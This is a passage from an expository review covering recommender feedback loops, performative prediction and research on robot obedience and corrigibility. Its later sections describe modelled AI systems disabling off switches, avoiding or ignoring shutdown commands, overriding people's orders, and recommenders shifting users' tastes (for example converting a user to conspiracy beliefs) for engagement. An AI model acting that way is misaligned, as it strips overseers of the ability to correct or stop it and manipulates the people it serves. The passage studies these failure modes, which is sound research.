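TikTok has such a button, labelled "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it with automated accounts. They trained an account to receive cooking videos, copied its viewing history to new accounts, and had these respond in different ways to the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with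 no history.

The button works, but users have to find it in the share menu or by pressing and holding a video. Its effect can also wear off. Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts go back to watching a topic after rejecting it for 200 videos. Among accounts that had rejected the topic by skipping, cooking videos returned in all five runs, fitness videos in four of five and sports-betting videos in two of five. Topics returned less often for accounts that had used the button. A user may want cooking videos to return, since people regain old interests, but someone trying to give up betting would have to keep resisting after every lapse.

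### Giving users no reason to steer

A platform could try to undo the effects of steering by working out what each user really wants, but people steer for many different reasons. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues propose removing the incentive instead. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy*, where κ is a minimum payoff, if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, a naive user does at least as well as a strategic one.
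2. The naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ.

The second condition is necessary because a platform that showed only videos everyone hates would meet the first, since nobody could gain by steering it. If a platform meets both conditions, users may as well respond naturally, and its data look as though the exogeneity assumption were true.

The film recommender fails the first condition, because naive behaviour brings the user 62.5 per hundred films and steering brings 74.25. Cen and colleagues' first suggestion is to offer several algorithms. If the user could choose a horror-only feed, regardless of past clicks, they could click on every film they liked in it and get 75. They would have no reason to hide their interest in comedies, and could switch feeds when their mood changed. The choice of feed also gives the platform information it would otherwise have to guess from clicks.

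The other intervention is an easy way to give feedback, so that users can report a bad feed without distorting their ordinary behaviour. A platform also learns from complaints which kinds of user its models leave out. But users can also steer the algorithm through feedback. In the music experiment, people changed how often they used the like and dislike buttons depending on how they thought the algorithm would use their responses. A feedback button removes the incentive to steer only if honest feedback gets users what they want.

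All of this assumes that users know how the algorithm works. Cen and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but expect the problems to be worse without it. The film example supports this view. Suppose the strategic user clicks on a comedy once by accident, and doesn't realise that the algorithm has now permanently ruled out their being a horror fan. Half the feed becomes comedies. If the user keeps ignoring them, clicks fall to 37.5 per hundred, well below the 62.5 from naive behaviour, and both the user and the platform are worse off.

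*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how real users rely on *folk theories*, informal beliefs about how an algorithm works. These can be wrong or out of date. Some TikTok users say "Not Interested" doesn't stop unwanted videos, although in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues it usually worked better than skipping. So a platform that became trustworthy in Cen and colleagues' sense would still collect distorted data until its users believed they could stop steering the algorithm.

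## A recommender that changes the tastes it measures

A listener can skip songs to steer a feed without changing their tastes, but a feed can also change the tastes themselves. Someone whose music app plays jazz every morning may come to like jazz more, and the app then measures a liking that it helped to create. If the app's model treats tastes as fixed, it counts the change as a better estimate of what the listener liked all along.

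### When a prediction changes its target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper describes this influence with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people would produce if the system used the model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every θ.

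Suppose an app predicts how much its listeners like jazz, and plays more jazz the higher its prediction θ. Their average liking would be 1 if the app had no influence, and each unit of prediction adds k to it:

average taste = 1 + kθ

The app starts with a prediction of 0. It then retrains repeatedly, each time setting θ to the average taste it has just measured.

| k | First four retrained predictions | Long-run result |
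|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows by 1 each time |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | grows faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | settles at 0.67 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates forever |

With k = 0.5, the app ends up predicting 2 and measuring 2, although the undisturbed taste was 1. Negative values of k describe listeners who get bored with what the app plays. A real rating scale has a maximum, so the growth has to stop. If the scale ends at 10 and k is 1.1, the app's prediction reaches 10 at the eighth retraining, and from then on its predictions are exact again.

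Once the app has settled at 2, its data look just like data from listeners whose taste was always 2. The earlier measurements rose from one retraining to the next, but tastes also change for other reasons, and companies routinely retrain their models to keep up. An engineer could detect the app's influence by deliberately changing the prediction. Setting θ to 1 would lower the average taste to 1.5, whereas a fixed taste would stay at 2.

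### Stable predictions and optimal ones

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for a system like this. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that this model brings about. Retraining then returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it brings about is as low as any model can achieve on its own data. In symbols, with "loss" standing for average prediction error,

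θ_stable minimises loss(θ) on D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal minimises loss(θ) on D(θ)

In the jazz example, both are 2 as long as the prediction does not affect how much tastes vary around the average. In general, neither property implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

The stable and optimal models can differ, as shown by an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, who use a biased coin instead of songs. Suppose a listener would finish 70% of loud songs and 30% of quiet ones without the app's influence. For every percentage point by which the app's prediction departs from 50%, the true rate moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which are the true rates under that model, and its average squared error is 0.188. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%. The true rates are then 77% and 23%, so its predictions are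 wrong, but its error is slightly lower, at 0.183. This is because exaggerated predictions push the listener towards more extreme habits, which makes each response easier to predict. The optimal model is best for forecasting, but the calculation does not measure whether the listener is better off.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

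The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, where the shift is the average distance outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means error rises steeply as the model moves away from its best value. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. For squared error in the jazz example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of k, so the condition is that k lies between −1 and 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is one half when k = 0.5.

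The condition is tight, because retraining can fail to converge if the loss lacks curvature, if its slope can change abruptly, or if ε is at least γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So retraining ends near the optimum when people respond only weakly to predictions.

### Memory and outside change

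The original theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But a listener who has heard jazz for a year may respond differently from one who has heard it for a day. The theory also assumes that the predictions cause every change in the data. Two papers from 2026 remove these assumptions.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions. In one of its examples, people like a song (taste 1) as long as the app's prediction is at most ½, but turn against it (taste 0) when the prediction is higher and the app promotes it, so no prediction is stable. If the app retrains only on the latest responses, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on its whole record, they go 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. People's taste still flips in every round,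 but in the long run no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on the same record.

Farina and Perdomo prove that this holds generally. If the loss is bounded and a deterministic learning algorithm's average regret goes to zero on any data, then a system that picks at random among all the models the algorithm has produced is stable, except for a gap no larger than the average regret. For losses with enough curvature, the gap shrinks about as fast as (log T)/T. Similarly, when people have memory and each response depends on everything the system has recommended, the models it used still do nearly as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same responses.

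Regret here compares models on the tastes that actually arose, and ignores the tastes that another model would have brought about. The jazz app that settled at 2 has no regret, and neither does the one that pushed its listeners to the end of the scale. Stability therefore doesn't show whether users are better off. It doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can have the highest error of all. Suppose that when the app predicts θ, between 0 and 4, average taste becomes 1 + 0.5θ and the variance between listeners becomes 10 − (θ − 2)². The average squared error is then 10 − 0.75(θ − 2)². Retraining still settles at 2, where this error is highest.

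Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let some of the data come from a source that the predictions do not affect:

data at time t = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × outside data

Suppose half the listeners ignore the app and have a taste for jazz of 1, while the other half respond to it with k = 1.5. If everyone responded like the second half, predictions would grow without limit. With the mixture, average taste is 1 + 0.75θ, where θ is the app's prediction, and retraining settles at θ = 4. That prediction matches the average but is wrong for every listener, because the responsive half now has a taste of 7 and the other half still has a taste of 1.

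In general, the outside share relaxes the condition for convergence to (1 − α)ε < γ/β, but it also lets the stable point move. Lee and Zrnic compare the learner's loss in each round with the loss at that round's stable point. Summed over all rounds, the difference is at most a constant times the sum of the learner's initial distance from the stable point and the distance the stable point travels during the run. This total stays bounded however long the system runs if the outside data stop changing, but the bound grows in proportion to time if they keep changing at a steady rate.

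Feedback can also amplify outside changes. If the independent half's liking rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.05 without feedback, but with feedback the stable point rises by 0.2. In simulations based on credit records, Lee and Zrnic found that a larger outside share lowered regret when the outside data were fixed and raised it when the data changed at random each round.

### How a taste follows the feed

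These results treat the response to recommendations as a black box. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use an explicit rule for how one person's taste moves. They represent the taste p and each item q as arrows of length 1. The person's liking for an item, p·q, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the person sees item q, their taste becomes

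p + η(p·q)q,

scaled back to length 1. The number η says how impressionable the person is. Taste moves towards an item the person likes and away from one they dislike, a pattern known as *biased assimilation* in research on political opinions.

If a recommender always shows the same liked item, the tangent of the angle between the item and the person's taste shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. If η is 0.1 and the angle starts at 45 degrees, the person's liking for the item rises from 0.71 to 0.93 after ten showings and is almost exactly 1 after fifty. The recommender's regret, its total loss compared with a perfect match in every round, is about 2.1 however long it runs. Dean and Morgenstern prove that regret stays bounded when the recommender keeps showing any item the person likes at all at the start.

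The recommender therefore loses very little by choosing the wrong favourite. If it always shows an item at 80 degrees, the person's liking for that item rises from 0.17 to 0.99 after 39 showings. The recommender's false belief becomes true, and a later check of the person's tastes would support it. This differs from the earlier example of a video service that never offers documentaries, where the belief stays false and only the evidence against it is missing.

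The result changes if the aim is to leave tastes as they were, which Dean and Morgenstern measure by the match between the person's current taste and their original one. Always showing one item then gives linear regret, unless the item matches the original taste exactly. In the 45-degree example, the loss approaches 0.29 per round, or about 290,000 over a million rounds. Across many people, the same process causes what they call *mode collapse*. Everyone's taste moves to the nearest available item, so people who began with slightly different tastes end up with identical ones.

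Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing items at random, with probabilities that make the items' pulls on the person's taste cancel out. If two items lie 30 degrees on either side of the person's taste, showing each half the time keeps the taste roughly in place. They prove that, with high probability, regret about changed tastes then grows only as the logarithm of time, given a suitable range of items and a person who becomes less impressionable over time. But the average liking is 0.87 instead of nearly 1, so regret about liking now grows linearly.

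Balancing two items is not enough if they lie 60 degrees on either side of the person's taste, because any accidental lean towards one grows until the person likes that item and dislikes the other. The recommender also has to know the original taste, but it can only find out by showing items, which changes the taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which it can still work out the original taste.

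Lankireddy and colleagues combine a similar pull on tastes with a bandit algorithm that assumes tastes are fixed. Under some conditions the algorithm learns the population's tastes despite this mistake. But how much it explores affects where those tastes end up, and algorithms that explore less can polarise users.

Researchers had found such feedback loops in earlier simulations. In 2018, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt reported that recommenders which learn from behaviour they have influenced can make users' choices more alike and leave users worse off. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues showed how a single user's interaction with a recommender can produce echo chambers and filter bubbles.

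Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues found that a film recommender offered users a narrower range of films over time, and that people who followed its suggestions had a positive experience. In the field experiment described earlier, engagement stayed different after a campaign ended, which shows that a temporary intervention can have lasting effects. But both studies recorded behaviour, which can change without a change in taste.

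### Forecasting and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that nobody had measured how often recommenders change tastes in harmful ways. They propose that designers forecast such changes before releasing a new recommender. They train a neural network to estimate each user's tastes from records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and what the user chose from them. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so they assume that users choose Boltzmann-rationally, and train the network until its estimates, combined with this assumption, predict the actual choices. To test a new recommender, they let it produce a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

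A forecast doesn't show whether a change in a user's tastes is harmful, so Carroll and colleagues compare the change with two baselines they consider reasonably safe, the user's starting tastes and "natural" shifts. Natural shifts are ideally the changes that would occur if a person could see and consider everything in the catalogue. Nobody can do that, so the researchers approximate them with the effects of a recommender that picks items at random. They then train a recommender on the sum of three scores, which value the chosen items by the user's current tastes, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with the random recommender.

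They tested this on simulated users, whose tastes shift towards whatever they expect the feed to provide. Users with certain tastes choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next choice, while a long-horizon one plans over the whole sequence of choices.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes | Total |
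|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' starting tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines.

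The penalised recommenders trained on the total, so they were bound to do well on it. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing tastes. It therefore shows what a long-horizon recommender can do, not how often real ones do it. A further test used the neural network's estimates in place of the simulated users' true tastes. A penalised long-horizon recommender trained on these estimates had a true total of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, and its value by natural tastes at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the harm. With real users, a designer would have only the estimates, which depend on the assumed choice rule. Different tastes can also lead to the same choices, as Carroll and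 colleagues acknowledge.

### Why a longer horizon can make steering pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the effect of the planning horizon with Bob, a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one has a value of −100 by his original tastes, but it also turns him into a believer, who values each later one at +100. If a system maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, it does best to convert him when it plans at least three rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of tastes and a one-way change between them. If the best achievable long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than before it, causing the change is optimal for any system with a long enough horizon.

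Short horizons are not safe either. Clickbait brings immediate engagement but makes users lose trust in later recommendations, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead does not account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of harmful influence and introduce another.

### The search for a neutral baseline

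Whether a recommender has changed someone's tastes depends on what those tastes would otherwise have been, a question that probably has no neutral answer. A baseline taken from a random feed reflects the catalogue, so on a service that stocks mostly celebrity gossip, a growing interest in gossip would look natural. Random content can also polarise people. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result by Hązła and colleagues that a population following the biased-assimilation rule, all shown the same randomly chosen content, almost surely splits into two opposed camps in the long run. Tastes also drifted under the random recommender in a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues. Starting tastes are no more neutral as a baseline, since earlier recommenders may have influenced them, and a system that preserves them discourages people from developing new interests.

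In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues present their baselines as a precaution and do not claim that the resulting tastes are good. They treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate, and accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes. They combine several baselines because they trust none of them fully. They also point out that leaving out the baselines is not neutral, because a system that maximises engagement alone does not penalise any change in taste, however large. This is a good argument for monitoring changes in taste, but a weaker one for training on the penalty, because the choice of baseline then helps determine which tastes the system promotes.

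The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. It compares eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change, and finds problems with all of them. One objective judges each action by the preferences the person would have had at that moment without the system. This gives the system no reason to help people develop better than they would have on their own, although that is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

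The same objective can also lead to harm, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would not pursue it without encouragement. An assistant that follows the objective uses the preferences he would naturally keep, so it would encourage him. If he then became a poet and hated it, the assistant would still keep him at it, because he would still want to be a poet under his natural preferences.

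A stricter objective allows only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. It rules out converting Bob, but when those preferences conflict strongly, it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can describe influence that seems harmful in one story and desirable in another, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. They doubt that a definitive one exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having settled which of a person's changing preferences should count.

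## A robot that misreads people and stops obeying them

An order to a household robot is more direct evidence of what a person wants than a click on a recommendation, but people sometimes give orders they regret. A robot meant to help therefore has to judge whether an order reflects what the person wants. If its model of the person is wrong, it may treat correct orders as mistakes and stop following them.

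### Inferring wants from orders

*Reward inference*, or inverse reinforcement learning, means working out what a person wants by observing what they do. Engineers use it because people find it hard to write down everything they want from a machine. The usual method starts with a list of things the person might want, assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each item based on the person's actions.

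Suppose a robot brings a person tea or coffee each morning. It assumes that the person always prefers the same drink, orders it 80% of the time and orders the other by mistake the rest of the time. Each order for tea multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each order for coffee divides them by 4. If the odds start even, three orders for tea raise them to 64 to 1. If the person then orders coffee, the odds fall only to 16 to 1, so a robot that brings whichever drink it thinks the person prefers will still bring tea.

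### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when such a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person, who knows the value, to allow the action or switch the robot off.

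Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some chance to the action being good and some to it being bad.

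If the person decides wrongly with probability e, and the action is good with probability p (at least one half), waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). The robot therefore waits only if

e < 1 − p,

that is, if the person is less likely to decide wrongly than the plan is to be harmful. A robot that is 60% sure of its plan will defer to someone who errs up to 40% of the time. At 95% it tolerates an error rate of only 5%, and a robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to anyone. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

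In their fuller model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the two alternatives, is

gain = σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose μ is 1 and the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U)). The gain is about 0.6 if σ is 3, but about −0.1 if σ is 1, so the more certain robot does better to bypass the switch.

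Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the person and the robot see different things, the robot can gain by disabling the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the person may sensibly stop an action that the robot has good evidence is safe.

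### Why obedience falls as the robot learns

The off-switch game has a single decision, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders over many rounds. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. As in a linear bandit, an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, which the robot has to infer from the orders.

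If the robot's model is right, the best policy is to choose the action with the highest expected reward under its current belief. Milli and colleagues prove that this policy never does worse on average than blind obedience. The two policies are the same only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot's estimate approaches the truth, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

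In the drinks example, suppose the person really does order the wrong drink 20% of the time, and each wrong drink counts as a loss of 1. A blindly obedient robot loses about 200 over 1,000 mornings. A learning robot soon loses almost nothing per morning, while its obedience falls from 100% on the first morning to about 80%. People who make more mistakes can gain more from a learning robot, but their orders are less informative, so the gain takes longer to arrive.

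### When the model leaves something out

Now suppose the person never makes a mistake when ordering, but likes tea from Monday to Saturday and coffee on Sunday. The robot's hypothesis class contains only people who want the same drink every day. The week's six orders for tea and one for coffee multiply the odds in favour of tea by 4⁵, or about 1,000. The robot therefore brings tea every Sunday and becomes surer each week that the person always wants tea. It brings 52 wrong drinks a year for as long as it runs, while an obedient robot would bring none.

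The robot's model predicts that one order in five will be a mistake, and one in seven appears to be, so its record doesn't look wrong. Only someone who sorted the orders by weekday would see the pattern.

Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models lacked some of these features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the right model, and still eventually reached the maximum gain. A robot with more features in its model can explain more orders, whereas one with too few tends to treat an order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

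A robot can also be wrong about how often people make mistakes. Suppose it starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the person prefers coffee, because most customers do. If it assumes that people order the drink they prefer 80% of the time, each order for tea multiplies the odds of tea by 4, so it brings tea from the second order on. If it assumes 60%, each order multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and it brings coffee for the first five mornings that the person orders tea.

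Milli and colleagues show that a robot avoids this problem if it ignores any prior belief and uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. If the robot is wrong about the amount of noise in people's orders, all its weights are wrong by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions doesn't change. This holds only if people are Boltzmann-rational, so it gives no protection against systematic mistakes.

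### A check for missing features

The maximum likelihood robot also follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues prove that no other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to a first order. The robot can use this to test its own model.

Suppose a robot judges music volume by one feature, which is −1 for soft, 0 for medium and 1 for loud. It prefers loud music if the feature's weight is positive and soft music if the weight is negative. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so if a person orders medium volume, the robot's model must be missing something.

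In the proposed check, the robot obeys all of its first ten orders. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would have followed almost all of them, it starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

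The check detects the medium-volume problem but not the Sunday coffee problem. An order for coffee makes sense on its own, since some people prefer coffee, and only the pattern of orders contradicts the model. In the simulated tasks, the check can also miss small gaps in the robot's model. With nine randomly generated features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacks just one of the ten relevant features would pass.

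### Errors that remove the reason to shut down

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a robot can't be relied on to accept correction if its willingness depends on the parts that may be faulty. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older name for the assistance games described below.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which, but the robot does not. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

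The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it rates both possible values above 1. In 5% of cases the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown command worth 0 doesn't help, because the robot treats the command as evidence about which of the two values is correct, and it rates both above shutting down.

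Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same damage. In the off-switch game, a robot whose prior assigns zero probability to its plan being harmful will never learn from being stopped that the plan was harmful. If it also believes that people sometimes make mistakes, it expects to gain by disabling the switch.

Carey then considers several safeguards. In each row of the table, the programmers have built the robot so that it must shut down if it receives the command.

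| Further conditions | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot avoid receiving the command | shuts down | 0.9 |
| It can avoid receiving the command | avoids it | negative |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as a working robot also does | 0 |
| It is compensated for shutting down, and avoiding the command costs it a little | shuts down | positive |
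| It is compensated for shutting down, and avoiding the command gains it a little | avoids the command | negative |

The compensation in the last two rows equals what the robot expected to gain by carrying on. It is meant to make the robot indifferent to being shut down, but it fails if the robot gains even slightly from avoiding the command, for example by reusing the parts of the shutdown button.

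Carey also shows how a robot can pass the check by Milli and colleagues and still be dangerous. Suppose its software treats two different actions as one. As long as the person chooses the better action, the robot predicts the merged action perfectly and passes the check. It then performs the worse action every time. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

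These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. The disagreement is about whether designers can make a robot uncertain about everything that matters. Carey doubts they can, because nobody can compute with every possible world and every possible set of values, and any approximation may leave out something important. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

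A related objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, is that an AI that has learned everything it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. An AI that stops deferring may be acceptable if its conclusions are right. But a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an online post about the off-switch game, describes an AI that is wrongly convinced that somebody loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are in denial about loving vanilla.

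### How much a small error matters

No model of people is perfect, so the value of reward inference depends on how much harm a small error in the model does. As described earlier, Hong and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small error can ruin the inferred reward, but that the damage is limited if people's behaviour meets a certain condition.

In their example of the bad case, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The robot sees one choice, 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes numbers near 0 but is oddly drawn to a tiny interval around 1, choosing numbers there with a billion times the probability the model predicts, before rescaling. The interval can be so narrow that the person hardly ever departs from the model, yet the robot infers a preference at the wrong end of the scale. A longer record of choices would usually reveal the real preference,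 because the person rarely chooses from that interval.

The condition that rules out such cases is *strong log-concavity*. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the unknown wants, to curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere, both for the person and for the model. Then

expected squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model.

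Suppose a robot learns someone's preferred temperature from their thermostat settings. It assumes that the settings vary around that temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree, which makes c equal to 1. But the person always aims 2 degrees too high, mistakenly believing that this heats the room faster. The divergence is 2²/2 = 2, so the bound on the squared error is 4. The robot's estimate is 2 degrees too high, so its squared error equals the bound. If the person aimed only half a degree too high, the estimate would be off by half a degree. In either case, more data from the same person would not reduce the error.

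Long horizons loosen the guarantee. For a person who is more short-sighted than the robot assumes, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most a constant times

|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ is the discount factor the robot assumes and γ₂ is the person's own. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 this expression is 5. For 0.99 and 0.98 it is 50, even though the two are ten times closer together.

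Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. In an example from Hong and colleagues, moving up in a small maze is a good choice if a reward is low or high but not if it is in between. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, their co-author Anca Dragan said that log-concavity probably isn't true of human behaviour, "but almost".

Their experiments support this optimism, since small errors in the model did little harm. In three simulated mazes, the robot had to infer the value of reaching a goal from the behaviour of simulated people who either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In a lunar-landing game, the robot had to infer where the landing pad was from players who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning the game.

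Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people attempting landings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the robot a series of models of the player, ranging from one that played almost perfectly to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the robot's estimate. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the robot had to infer only a single number, and ten people playing one game can't represent the full range of human biases.

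### Options that people never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

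Freedman and colleagues divide a robot's errors about which options a person has into five classes and simulate each in small mazes containing lava. In most runs the error made no difference to the robot's performance. In the worst class, average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less in the two most similar classes. In this class, the best option the robot considers isn't available to the person, and the person has other options that the robot doesn't consider. The person's choice can then be the worst one on the robot's list. If someone who hates lava has only bad paths and takes the least bad one, a robot that thinks all the alternatives were better concludes that the person wants long walks through lava.

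Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, which makes the worst class less likely. This doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake is to assume too many options. It also wouldn't have helped in another of their simulations, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava, and this extra path led to a regret of 0.67. A choice that isn't on the robot's list is less dangerous, because the robot can then detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

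### People who are still learning

Most reward inference assumes that a person's behaviour does not change over time. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a person who was still learning to find rewards in a small maze. The robot considered 25 possible sets of preferences and initially gave the right one a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, a robot that modelled the person as already experienced had barely raised that probability. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them.

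A rough model of the person's learning was usually enough to do much better. Learners can even reveal more about their preferences than experienced people do. Suppose someone presses one of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana at random. An experienced person knows that the buttons are equivalent, so their choices reveal nothing. A beginner who gets a banana and then tries the other button probably prefers apples.

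### Plans that take a long time

Long-term plans cause another difficulty. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors elsewhere can make it less accurate than the wrong one.

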